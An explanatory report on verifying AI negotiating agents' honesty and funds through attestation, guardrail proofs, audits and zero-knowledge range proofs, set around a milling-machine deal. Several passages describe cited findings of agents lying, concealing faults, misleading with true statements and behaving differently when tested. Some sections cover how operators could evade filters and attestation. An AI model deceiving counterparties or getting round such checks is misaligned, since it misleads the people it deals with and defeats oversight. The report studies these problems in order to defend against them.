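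The 7.5 score is open to question, because *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, records a second rating from April 2026. That rating differs only in treating the damage as confined to the vulnerable component, which lowers the score under the standard formula to 6.3, or medium rather than high. However, Cocos AI published two further advisories in August about attestation within the handshake, each with a score of 9.1.

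For the milling machine, who controls the server matters more. A workshop that runs its own server has physical access, plenty of time and a reason to cheat, so the difficulty the Cocos AI developers describe is lowest there. If an unrelated cloud company runs the server, the workshop would need that company's help or a remotely exploitable flaw. The formal analysis also covers only attestation by one side, not two agents attesting to each other.

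### Draft formats for AI agents

A raw hardware report has no standard place for facts about an AI agent, such as which model it uses. RFC 9711, which the IETF published in 2025, defines a general format for attestation statements called the Entity Attestation Token. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes entries for facts about agents. The workshop's token could contain a hash of its language model, a hash of the policy on what input the model may take, a list of the services the agent may call, and the identity of its principal. It could also contain other tokens, so that an agent with two models lists each separately.

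The proposal is at an early stage. Messous, of Huawei, published it in February 2026 as an individual draft with an expiry date of 27 August 2026, and its sections on security and privacy are empty. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Huang and colleagues had proposed a related set of entries in March 2025. Messous says his version uses claims that a verifier can measure, while theirs uses abstract capabilities.

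Only some of his entries can be measured. A program in the enclave can hash the model file, and the seller can compare the result with a published hash. But no chip can measure which data went into training the model, or whether the named principal stands behind the agent, so for those entries the seller needs a signature from someone who knows. Similarly, for models that a cloud provider keeps secret, the draft has the token name the model and the verifier check that name against an endorsement from the provider.

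## Can an agent prove that it follows an honesty policy?

An attestation report identifies the program that the workshop's agent runs, but the seller cares more about whether the agent tells the truth. To show that it does, the workshop could adopt an honesty policy and attest to whatever enforces it. An honesty policy is the rules, filter or model that determine which statements the agent may make to a counterpart.

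Suppose the agent works from a private file that lists the machine's value to the workshop ($100,000), the workshop's bank balance ($140,000) and the agent's spending limit ($90,000). The workshop could instruct the agent never to contradict this file, or have a filter check each outgoing message against it. It could also restrict the agent to sentences that a fixed program derives from the file, or choose a model trained or tested for honesty.

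### An instruction not to lie

The easiest honesty policy to implement is a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. The program in the enclave hashes the prompt and the model and puts the hashes in its report. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a similar check in a simulated network, where an agent cannot run if its prompt, model or tools differ from the approved versions. The simulation produces no signed reports, so a real workshop would have to add hardware attestation.

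The seller then knows that the model received the instruction, but not that the model obeys it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared the moves that agents announced in a sustainability game with the moves they then made. It counted 44% of announcements as dishonest when the set-up did not permit lying, and 65% when it did. Some of these agents may have changed their plans, but the rate is too high for a seller to rely on an instruction alone.

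A dishonest workshop can also undo the honesty instruction elsewhere in the prompt. It will not want to publish the whole prompt, which contains its bargaining strategy, so it might publish only the line about honesty. The unpublished part could tell the agent to treat $75,000 as its limit whenever the seller asks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a language model inside an enclave inspects private code and publishes a verdict tied to the code's hash. Such an auditor could read the workshop's full prompt and look for clauses that cancel the public one. The seller would then depend on the auditor's judgement, and the workshop could try different wordings until one got past it.

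### A filter on outgoing messages

With a filter, the seller no longer has to assume that the negotiating model obeys. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves a filter has run. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the filter, or guardrail. An Amazon Nitro enclave, which is an isolated virtual machine, loads the wrapper and measures it. The developer then adds the private agent, which the enclave does not measure. The wrapper handles all the agent's inputs and outputs and applies the filter. For each reply, the enclave signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the incoming message and the reply. Anyone can check this report against the published wrapper without seeing the agent.

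The team simulated three kinds of tampering: changing a line of the filter's code (10 attempts), changing a byte of the signed report (100) and changing the reply afterwards (100). Verification detected the tampering every time. But hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, and the team's simulations did not test whether an agent could get past the filter by wording its messages carefully.

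The enclave made filtering and replying 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Each report took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. The enclave also needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server. The extra cost hardly matters for the milling machine, since two full days of talks would cost about $9 instead of 50 cents.

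The filter's quality is a bigger problem. The team tried two filters. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe text, where 1 is perfect. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims, scored 0.76 on false ones. Loki is closer to what a negotiation needs, but no web search can reveal how much the workshop would pay.

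Jin and his co-authors say that their system does not prove safety. Filters make mistakes, and because the filter is public, a malicious developer can practise against it until some wording gets through. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and skip the filter. They suggest limiting the agent's private part to text prompts, so that it contains no code to execute. They also want verifiers to insist on filters that the community has tested and regards as best practice.

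Another limit is that the agent's model, GPT-5.1, did not run in the enclave. The wrapper called both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard through outside APIs, so even the filter's verdicts came from a server that the enclave could not measure. The published code shows which service the wrapper contacts, but the user must decide whether to trust it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what a provider could change behind an API without the client noticing, including the model's size and its system prompt. It aims to let providers prove which model produced a reply without revealing the weights or prompts.

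The team's chat version also leaves the incoming message out of the signed hash. In a negotiation, the workshop could take its agent's genuine "Yes" to "Can you collect the machine on Friday?" and present it as the answer to "Is $75,000 your limit?"

A filter for bargaining would need a definition of a lie. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, has a language model compare each statement with the speaker's private instructions. It counts a statement as a lie if it invents an approval or constraint, or makes a false claim about the speaker's budget, limits or alternatives to the deal. Applied to the workshop's file, this definition would rule out "We have only $70,000" and "My boss won't approve more than $75,000." It would allow a true statement that the agent chose in order to mislead.

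### A program with a fixed list of sentences

The workshop can get round a filter because a language model can phrase the same idea in many ways. A fixed program could restrict the model to a published list of sentences, such as "We hold at least $___" or "I do not answer questions about our limit." The model would still choose the offers and pick the sentences, but the program would insert a figure only if the file supports it. It would reject "We hold at least $150,000" because the file shows $140,000.

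The enclave measures the program and its list, and the seller can read both, so the seller knows every sentence the agent could send. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gives some reason to think simple code can enforce rules of this kind, since it checks a negotiating agent's duties without a language model as judge.

If the workshop wants to keep the program secret, it could use the method in *Attestable Audit* (2026). In that method, an auditing program inside an enclave examines private code and attests that the code has a stated property. The code's owner can supply a mathematical proof of the property, which the auditor checks without disclosing the code or the proof.

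The workshop still writes the file and can mislead the seller by putting false figures in it. It could also change the figures halfway through the talks, so the program should hash the file together with a long random number at the start and include the hash in every report. The agent also becomes less useful, because it cannot answer an unexpected question about the machine's foundations or propose an unusual delivery plan. If the workshop adds a free-text box to solve this, it needs a filter again.

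### Why a model's hash says little about its behaviour

Reading a short program's code can show whether it will lie, but nobody can read the eight billion numbers, called weights, that make up even a small language model and tell whether it will lie. A hash of the weights does not help, because a tiny change to them alters the hash but may leave the model's behavior the same.

Cryptographic proofs have the same difficulty. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to prove that a certain model produced a reply, but the proof covers a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic. The paper warns that a commitment to this version "cannot certify that it behaves like its parent", the original model.

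One response is to attest to a property instead of an identity. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier in property attestation gets a list of acceptable measurements from a trusted authority and checks that the reported one is on it. For the workshop's model, the chip maker would vouch for the hash, and an auditor would vouch that the model with this hash had passed an honesty test.

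A monitor can also check an agent's conduct directly. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes this for agents on supercomputers, where a monitor attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. A bargaining agent's actions are mostly sentences, so a monitor, like the filter, would have the problem of judging what they mean.

### Attestable audits

The seller may not trust an auditor that the workshop pays, and the workshop may not want to hand over its model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to deal with both problems:

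1. If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it by storing each weight less precisely, and attests that the small version came from the full one.
2. The model's owner and the auditor send the model and the test to an enclave in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
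3. When someone uses the model, an enclave checks its hash against that record. It returns each reply with a report that links the model, the question, the reply and the score.

Keeping the test secret in step 2 matters for honesty, because a workshop that knew the questions could train its model to pass them.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. They covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content, but not honesty. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. If the workshop tested the compressed model and then bargained with the uncompressed one, the seller would have to assume that compression had not changed the model's honesty.

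Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but by their prices, it is about 48 times. They list $5.80 for 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The 21.7 figure matches their price for the ordinary processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 100-token message would take 54 seconds. They expect a version on protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

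*PAL\*M* already uses such hardware, an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100, and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. It extends *Laminator* (2024), which attests to properties of machine-learning models. *PAL\*M*'s report on a test result covers the hashes of the model, the test data and the score. Its report on a conversation also covers everything said so far, so the workshop could not present a "Yes" to one question as the answer to another. *PAL\*M* can also attest that a model was trained on a particular dataset. The workshop could use this to show that it had trained its agent on examples of honest bargaining, though not that the training had worked. Like SEV-SNP, *PAL\*M* is not designed to protect against physical attacks.

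In all of these systems, the seller gets proof of how someone obtained a score but must judge for itself how much weight to give the score. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) draws the same distinction for a model that scores research proposals: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

### What a test of negotiating honesty would have to cover

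An agent can mislead without stating a falsehood, so a test for false statements alone would miss much deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (true statements that mislead by emphasis or implication). It also treats false promises as a separate subject of deception. The table applies this scheme to the milling machine.

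| What the test looks for | Example | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The buyer's agent says "We have only $70,000." | The agent's private file |
| Omission | The seller's agent does not mention a worn spindle | A rule on what each side must disclose |
| Pragmatic distortion | The buyer's agent says "I am authorised to pay $75,000" when its limit is $90,000 | A judgement of what the listener will infer |
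| False promise | The buyer's agent says it will leave at any price above $75,000, but means to stay | A record of what it does next |

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks. All of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. These benchmarks are poorly suited to bargaining agents like those studied by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, which misled mostly with technically true statements. Such an agent could pass a fabrication test and still mislead in every deal.

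The test should also resemble the job. An agent may be less honest when it can earn $15,000 by misleading the other party than when nothing is at stake, so the test should reward profit and have the agent play each side of the negotiation. It should include the workshop's prompt, since the bare model's score is weak evidence of how the model behaves when told to bargain hard. The test should also be disguised, because some models behave differently when they recognise one.

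An agent's offers matter as well as its messages. After Miceli-Barone and his co-authors trained a model to make a profit, its messages stayed as bland as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. A judge that read only the messages would have found little to object to.

Even a perfect test result can't prove that an agent never lies. If an agent told no lies in 500 independent test negotiations, the tester could be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than about 0.6% of such negotiations. A seller could accept that rate, but the figure applies only if the seller's negotiation resembles the ones in the test.

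### Misleading the seller within the policy

Even if the workshop's agent has an accurate file and a filter that blocks every false statement, the workshop can still choose which truths to tell. Its agent might say "A dealer sold this model for $65,000 last month" and leave out that the machine had a cracked bed. If the file contains the sale but not the crack, even a filter that checks for omissions can't detect this one.

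The agent can also mislead the seller with a true statement. "I am authorised to pay $75,000" is literally true of an agent that may pay $90,000, but a seller that takes $75,000 as the limit will settle for $67,500, just as if the agent had lied. The fixed list of sentences handles this better than a filter does, because the published wording can be "at least $75,000" and the seller knows that the agent has no other way to put it. However, the agent could still suggest a limit near $75,000 by raising its offers in shrinking steps, such as $70,000, $73,000, $74,500 and $74,900.

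Silence is harder to classify. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model that played a seller with a known transmission fault kept quiet about it when disclosure threatened the sale. A monitor that compared the sellers' private reasoning with their messages flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations. The judging rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), by contrast, do not treat an open refusal to disclose something as deception. An open refusal differs from silence because the listener knows that something is being withheld. "I won't discuss its repair history" gives the buyer a reason to send an engineer, whereas "It has always run well", from a seller that knows about the spindle fault, makes an inspection seem unnecessary. An honesty policy can therefore permit refusals, but the agent should refuse a given question whatever the true answer is, because refusing only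 when the truth is unfavorable would reveal the answer.

Finally, the workshop's owner can phone the seller and falsely say that the bank won't let the workshop go above $75,000. The enclave has no record of the call, and every report from the agent remains valid. If the seller asked the agent to confirm the claim, an honest agent could not. But if the agent's policy is to refuse all questions about its limit, its refusal does not expose the lie. An honest firm would choose the same policy to protect its real limit, so the seller cannot tell which kind of firm it is dealing with.

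The seller's best defence is to treat the call as cheap talk, even if the agent's own statements have been verified. The two firms could also agree beforehand that only statements made through the attested agents count. This would make it harder for the owner to pass off the call as part of the negotiation, but the call could still influence the seller. Instead of calling, the owner could also send an email, drop a hint to a shared supplier, or have a second agent with no honesty policy sound out the seller first.

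## Can an agent prove that it has enough money?

The workshop has $140,000 in the bank and wants the seller to know only that it has at least $90,000. Its own file cannot settle this, because the workshop wrote it, but the bank can sign the balance in a form that hides the figure:

1. The bank looks up the balance and computes a *commitment* to it, a value that fixes the number without showing it. The bank signs a credential that contains the commitment, the time, an expiry date and the public key of the workshop's agent. It privately gives the agent the numbers that open the commitment.
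2. The seller's agent asks for proof of at least $90,000 and sends a nonce.
3. The workshop's agent proves that the bank signed the credential and that the balance minus $90,000 is not negative. The proof incorporates the nonce, so an old proof would fail.
4. The seller's agent checks the proof against the bank's public key, and makes sure that the credential has not expired and that the bank has not revoked it.

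In the simplest version of step 3, the agent shows the seller the signed credential with the balance hidden inside it. More private versions also hide the bank's signature.

### Fixing a number without showing it

The usual choice is a Pedersen commitment, *C = gᵛhʳ*, where *v* is the balance in dollars, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are public elements of a group, a set of values that a computer can multiply and divide. In a small example that keeps only remainders after division by 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, a commitment to *v* = 5 with *r* = 3 is 2⁵ × 3³ = 864, which leaves a remainder of 13, so *C* = 13.

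The commitment hides *v* because every possible *v* has exactly one *r* that gives 13. For example, *v* = 2 with *r* = 2 gives 2² × 3² = 36, which also leaves a remainder of 13. Someone who sees only the 13 therefore learns nothing about *v*, however powerful their computer.

The commitment should also be binding, meaning that the workshop cannot later claim that the commitment contains a different balance. Anyone who could open one commitment as both (*v*, *r*) and (*v′*, *r′*) could compute (*v* − *v′*)/(*r′* − *r*), the power of *g* that equals *h*. In the small example this power is 8, which anyone can find by trial. Real groups have more than 10⁷⁵ elements, and nobody knows a practical way to find the power on an ordinary computer. A buyer with a large quantum computer could find it and forge proofs, but the balances in old commitments would stay secret.

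The seller can subtract the threshold without knowing the balance. It divides *C* by *g*⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and gets *D = gᵛ⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰hʳ*, a commitment to the difference. For the workshop, the difference is 50,000.

### Proving that the difference is not negative

The exponents wrap around like hours on a clock, so a group has no true negative numbers. If a buyer had only $70,000, the difference of −20,000 would count as a very large positive number. The agent therefore has to give a range proof, which shows that the difference is small enough to write in a stated number of binary digits, or bits.

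In binary, 50,000 is 1100001101010000, which has sixteen bits. The agent makes a separate commitment to each bit, from *C₀* for the last to *C₁₅* for the first. It picks the random numbers so that *C₀* × *C₁*² × *C₂*⁴ × … × *C₁₅*³²⁷⁶⁸ equals *D*, which the seller can check. The agent must then show that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without showing which.

A commitment to 0 has the form *Cᵢ = hʳ*. To show that it knows *r*, the agent sends *hʷ* for a random *w*, the seller replies with a random challenge *e*, and the agent answers *z = w + er*. The seller checks that *hᶻ = hʷ × Cᵢᵉ*. An agent that knew *e* in advance could cheat by choosing *z* first and then computing an opening message that passes the check.

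The proof for a bit uses this trick. The agent gives one such proof for *Cᵢ*, which works if the bit is 0, and one for *Cᵢ/g*, which works if the bit is 1. It fakes the false one with a challenge it chooses itself. The two challenges must add up to the seller's *e*, so the agent can fake only one of the proofs. The seller cannot tell which one it faked.

In practice, the agent computes the challenge by hashing everything sent so far, including the seller's nonce, so it needs to send only one message. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) warn in *Bulletproofs* that the hash must also cover the statement being proved, or a dishonest agent can prove false statements.

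### Shorter proofs, and how wide the range should be

Proving each bit separately takes up a lot of space. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) measured proofs of 14.1 kilobytes for 16 bits and 56.5 kilobytes for 64 bits. Bünz et al.'s Bulletproofs method needs only 672 bytes for 64 bits.

The agent treats the bits as a list of numbers, **a**, and subtracts 1 from each to make a second list, **b**. If every entry of **a** is 0 or 1, multiplying each entry of **a** by the matching entry of **b** gives only zeros. To check all these products at once, the seller multiplies them by successive powers of a random number and checks whether the total is zero. A list with a wrong entry would almost never pass. The agent combines this test with the requirement that the bits add up to the right number. This leaves a single equation about the *inner product* of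 two lists, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

Sending both lists would take about 4 kilobytes for 64 bits and would reveal the bits. The agent therefore masks the lists with random numbers and repeatedly folds each in half. For each fold, the agent splits both lists into left and right halves, and the seller supplies a random *x*. The folded lists are *x***a**ₗ + *x*⁻¹**a**ᵣ and *x*⁻¹**b**ₗ + *x***b**ᵣ. Their inner product equals the old one plus two extra terms, which the agent fixes by sending two group elements before it sees *x*. Six folds reduce each list from 64 entries to one.

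For *n* bits, the whole proof contains 2·log₂(*n*) + 4 group elements and 5 ordinary numbers. For 64 bits, that is 16 + 5 = 21 items of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. The proof needs no *trusted setup*, a preparatory step in which a dishonest organiser could keep a secret that lets them forge proofs.

The number of bits affects privacy because it sets an upper limit on the range. A 16-bit proof shows that the difference is at most 65,535, so the seller would also learn that the balance is below $155,536. A buyer with $200,000 could not make the 16-bit proof. The table uses Gopalakrishna's measurements on one virtual processor core.

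| Bits | The proof also reveals that the balance is below | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $155,536 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 32 | About $4.3 billion | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| 64 | About $18 quintillion | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |

A proof for the widest range is only 128 bytes longer than one for the narrowest, so every buyer might as well use the widest. If buyers chose their own ranges, each choice would reveal roughly how much money the buyer had.

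Gopalakrishna's system ran between working software agents. In its main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order of $7.35 million is within a $10 million cap. The workshop's proof subtracts the limit from the amount, instead of the amount from the limit.

### Revealing part of a credential

The bank could avoid this mathematics by signing the sentence "at least $90,000", but it would need to know the threshold in advance. It could instead sign such sentences for many thresholds and let the agent reveal one. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines SD-JWT, an IETF standard that makes this possible. The bank hashes each sentence together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. The agent sends the seller the signed list, one sentence and its random number. The seller hashes the sentence and number together and checks that the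 result is on the list.

The bank might list "at least $10,000", "at least $20,000" and so on. If it included only the true statements, a seller who counted fourteen hashes would know that the balance was between $140,000 and $150,000. The standard recommends adding decoy hashes when the number of items could reveal information.

SD-JWT also lets the agent sign the seller's nonce and name, so that the seller cannot pass the evidence off as its own. But every seller sees the same bank signature, so two sellers who compared signatures would know they had the same buyer. To prevent this, the bank can issue a batch of credentials, one for each seller, with different keys and random numbers. Issuing a batch does not stop a seller from sending its credential back to the bank, which would then learn where its customer was shopping.

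BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, avoid both problems. The agent can use one signature to make any number of proofs that the bank signed certain values, and neither the sellers nor the bank can link them. It can also attach a range proof to a value it keeps hidden. However, the bank has to adopt a new signature type, and much of the hardware that protects signing keys supports only older ones such as ECDSA.

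Recent work tries to get the same privacy from ECDSA itself. The usual version of ECDSA relies on arithmetic that does not suit the fast methods in most zero-knowledge systems. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2024) describe a proof system that works around this problem. It takes 60 milliseconds to prove that someone holds a valid ECDSA signature, and 1.2 seconds on a phone to produce a complete proof about a standard mobile identity document. In a later talk, *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (2025), they explain that they kept the existing document formats because coordinating people around new standards is difficult.

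Google Wallet uses this system for age checks, according to Mohnblatt's *Highlights of libZK, the Google Wallet ZKP*. A similar proof could compare a signed balance with $90,000, and the bank would not need to make a commitment. The proofs are large, at about 300 kilobytes according to eid-privacy's web page *Longfellow*, but their size hardly matters for one purchase.

Preparation time could matter more. eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) reports that a competing system, Crescent, needs 20 seconds on a workstation to prepare an SD-JWT and 140 seconds for a mobile driving licence. Crescent does this once per credential, which is acceptable for a licence that lasts years, but a bank balance may need a new credential every few minutes.

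### Standards and wallets in late 2026

The European Union is building the largest public system for such credentials. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that every member state must offer at least one digital wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private firms must accept the wallets a year later. Both companies and individuals may use them. The underlying law, Regulation 2024/1183, directs states to integrate privacy technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs.

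Most countries looked likely to launch their digital identity wallets late or with limited functions. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time, while six others had a test version. Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок* predicted that only three countries would miss the deadline. The more pessimistic count fits better with Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. It reported a few weeks before the deadline that the European Commission's register listed no national wallet as certified. One industry executive thought meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027.

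Even a wallet launched on time would not yet help the workshop much. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, and Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that the first version can present credentials but not authorise payments. The early plans centre on identity papers and driving licences. Mediapool reports that banks must accept wallets from July 2027, but accepting a customer's identity document does not require a bank to issue credentials about balances. A seller with no registration in a member state also could not sign up to request data from a wallet.

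The closest development in the United States is a partnership described in Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases*. ID.me is connecting its identity wallet to Plaid's tools for verifying bank accounts to make benefit payments more secure.

Agents also need an agreed way to send each other proofs. Gopalakrishna found no such method in the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, two common standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other. Gopalakrishna built an extension that works with both, but it is still a proposal.

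If the workshop's bank issues no credentials, an enclave could read the balance from the bank over an encrypted connection and make the commitment itself. Gopalakrishna's design puts a hash of the commitment in the enclave's attestation report and a hash of the report in the proof, so that nobody can substitute a different commitment or report. The tests used a mock attestation service instead of real hardware. Later sections cover proofs from web sessions, which serve a similar purpose.

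### Money that moves after the bank signs

Suppose the bank signs a credential at 9:00, the workshop pays $60,000 in wages at 9:30, and the agent proves at 11:00 that it has $90,000. The proof passes, although only $80,000 is left. The bank could make each credential expire after ten minutes, but the agent would then need up to 96 credentials over two eight-hour days of talks, and the talks would stall whenever the bank's system was down. The bank could also tell from the requests when its customer was bargaining.

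Revocation is less suitable. The bank doesn't know which threshold the agent has proved, so it would have to revoke the credential after every withdrawal. The bank may also learn where its customer used the credential if the seller has to contact the bank to check for revocation, as Fett and colleagues point out.

Neither method keeps the money in the account until payment is due on Friday. To keep it there, the bank can place a hold on $90,000 and sign a credential about the hold instead of the balance. At 5% interest, a week's hold would cost the workshop at most about $86. More seriously, it would leave only $50,000 available, which isn't enough for the wages, so the workshop would have to borrow $10,000 or pay its staff late.

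### The same balance shown to ten sellers

The workshop could show each of ten sellers a true proof that it has at least $90,000. This does no harm if it is comparing ten machines and will buy one. But if it agrees to buy all ten, it owes up to $900,000 and can pay only one or two of the sellers.

Privacy protections make this harder to detect. Sellers who received the same SD-JWT could discover the overlap by comparing signatures, but BBS proofs and batches of credentials are designed to prevent that comparison. A seller worried about reuse should ask for a hold tied to its own deal. The credential could contain a hash of the draft contract and a random number, so that the bank would not learn who the seller was. The bank would refuse a second hold of $90,000, because only $50,000 would be free. The workshop could give this assurance to only one seller at a time, and would lose some of the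 advantage of shopping around.

### Borrowed money and careless banks

A friend could lend the workshop $90,000 for the morning, much like the "leased" funds that Bannon pretended to arrange. Issuing new credentials frequently would not help, since two firms could pass the same $90,000 back and forth and each prove that it had the money at the right moment. The bank could instead sign the lowest balance over the past 90 days, and the agent could use that figure in its range proof. This would wrongly exclude an honest firm that took out a loan last week to buy the machine. A hold or escrow until payment avoids the problem, but ties up the buyer's cash.

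All these remedies depend on the bank. A clerk may read the wrong account, or a thief may steal the bank's signing key. The seller can choose to accept only banks it knows, but this shuts out honest customers of small or foreign banks. *Coconut* (2018) describes a system in which several authorities jointly issue a credential, so that the seller does not have to rely on a single issuer. This suits a cryptocurrency balance that all the authorities can see on a public ledger. For an ordinary bank account, the other authorities would need access to the bank's records.

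If a credential hides the seller's identity from the bank, the seller could have to bear the loss from a mistake, as the casino did in the Playboy Club case, unless the bank has promised to cover it. The bank would charge for that promise, as it does for a letter of credit.

### What the threshold gives away

The agent's choice of $90,000 can tell the seller something. Suppose the seller had guessed that the machine was worth $80,000 to the workshop, so splitting the difference with its own $60,000 would give a price of $70,000. If the workshop volunteers proof that it has at least $90,000, the seller may raise its guess to that figure and ask for $75,000. The proof would then cost the workshop $5,000, even though its balance stayed secret.

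The seller could set one threshold for everybody, such as an asking price of $100,000. Passing it would reveal little about what a particular buyer was willing to pay, but a buyer with $85,000 could not take part even though it could afford an $80,000 deal. Alternatively, the two sides could agree on a price first, and the buyer could then prove it has that amount. The seller then risks spending two days on a buyer that cannot pay.

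The agent should also refuse to prove one threshold after another. A seller who knew only that the balance was below $1,024,000 could ask for proof that it was at least $512,000, then $256,000 or $768,000 depending on the answer, and so on. If the agent proved every threshold it could, ten questions would narrow the balance to a $1,000 range.

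## Why can it not prove that it has no more to spend?

Even if the workshop answered every threshold question the seller asked, the answers would cover only the account in the credential. Suppose the workshop wants to support its claim that it has only $70,000. It moves $70,000 of its $140,000 to a second bank and asks the first bank for a new credential. Its agent then reverses the range proof to show that $70,000 minus the balance is not negative. The bank's signature is genuine, the proof is valid, and the account holds no more than $70,000, but the workshop still has $140,000 across the two banks.

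The workshop can prove "We have at least $90,000" with one true document, because any other money it has can't make the statement false. To prove "We have at most $70,000", it would have to show the seller every account, credit line and relative who might help, because a single source left out could make the statement false. For example, the workshop could show ten small accounts and leave out an eleventh.

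Che and Gale (2000), in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer*, study a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good or how much the buyer can pay. The seller can require the buyer to disclose its finances or to post a cash bond equal to its reported budget. Under either rule, the buyer "cannot exaggerate his budget, but he can still conceal it."

A seller can sometimes learn a buyer's whole budget by rewarding buyers who show more cash. In one of Che and Gale's examples, scaled up here to the price of a milling machine, a buyer's cash and the value it puts on the good always add up to $200,000. The seller charges $200,000 minus whatever bond the buyer posts. A buyer with $140,000 therefore values the good at $60,000. It posts all its cash, because every dollar it held back would raise the price by a dollar, and it pays $60,000.

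The bond works because richer buyers in the example want the good less. Che and Gale also prove that a bond gains the seller nothing when, roughly, richer buyers tend to value the good more. That seems more likely for machine tools. The seller would then want to charge richer buyers more, so those buyers have good reason to hide their money.

### Four meanings of "our budget"

"Our budget is at most $70,000" can mean several things, and evidence that supports one of them may be useless for another.

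| What the workshop means | What could make it false | Could evidence establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| We own no more than $70,000 in total | An account or building that the seller has not seen | Only a complete record of the firm's property could |
| We can raise no more than $70,000 by Friday | An overdraft, or a loan from the owner's brother | No, because someone may agree to lend tomorrow |
| We have set aside no more than $70,000 for this machine | A higher figure that the owner has approved privately | Partly, if binding rules make the owner publish the figure |
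| The machine is worth no more than $70,000 to us | Profits that only the owner can estimate | No |

The machine's value to the workshop is the owner's judgement, and it can change during the talks. If a customer places a large order on the second day, that value might rise from $100,000 to $120,000 while the bank balance stays the same. The workshop could show the seller the order to prove the machine has become more useful, but it can't prove that no such order exists.

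US labour law has had to separate some of these meanings, because an employer that says in wage talks that it cannot afford a raise may have to show the union its books. In the leading case, the Truitt company told a union that it could not afford a raise of more than 2½ cents an hour. The union asked to see the books and the company refused, according to *Labor Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that such a refusal can support a finding of bad-faith bargaining. The Court reasoned that a claim worth making in bargaining is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy" (vLex, *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co*).

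The Court did not define inability to pay. In 1991 the NLRB, the federal labour board, reversed its decision against Nielsen Lithographing, a printing firm that had said only that higher labour costs would put it at a competitive disadvantage. *SDBC Holdings, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* quotes the board's view that claiming a competitive disadvantage is different from claiming financial inability. An employer may therefore have to show its accounts if it says it can't pay more, but not if it says it won't because its rivals pay less. A firm with money in the bank thus has good reason to say that it won't.

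### Audits and registries

Audited accounts are better evidence than a single bank credential because an accountant has looked for other bank accounts, but they still describe the past. If the auditor signed off the workshop's accounts for December and the talks take place the following October, the workshop has had ten months to earn or borrow more. According to JD Supra, one union asked the port operator Ports America for five years of tax returns, audited income statements and wage forms, which suggests how much documentation a claim of poverty can require.

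The accounts also cover only the firm, so a seller that sees nothing else learns little about what the firm's owner could add. LexPlug's *SDBC Holdings, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* describes a dispute at Stella D'oro, whose owner, Brynwood, had recently invested $3.1 million. Brynwood was willing to spend another $6 million to leave the union's pension plan, and to cover losses while it made the business profitable. The court found that the company had not really claimed to be unable to pay.

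A firm can also make itself poor. In a case before Judge Washington of a US appeals court, a union suggested that excessive executive salaries or shareholders draining the assets might explain an employer's inability to pay. The workshop's owner could pay himself a $70,000 dividend the day before the talks and lend the money back to the business afterwards.

An enclave could make an audit less intrusive. It could process the workshop's books and report only whether the listed accounts add up to more than $70,000, without showing the seller the wage bill or the customers' names. But it could still check only the accounts in the books.

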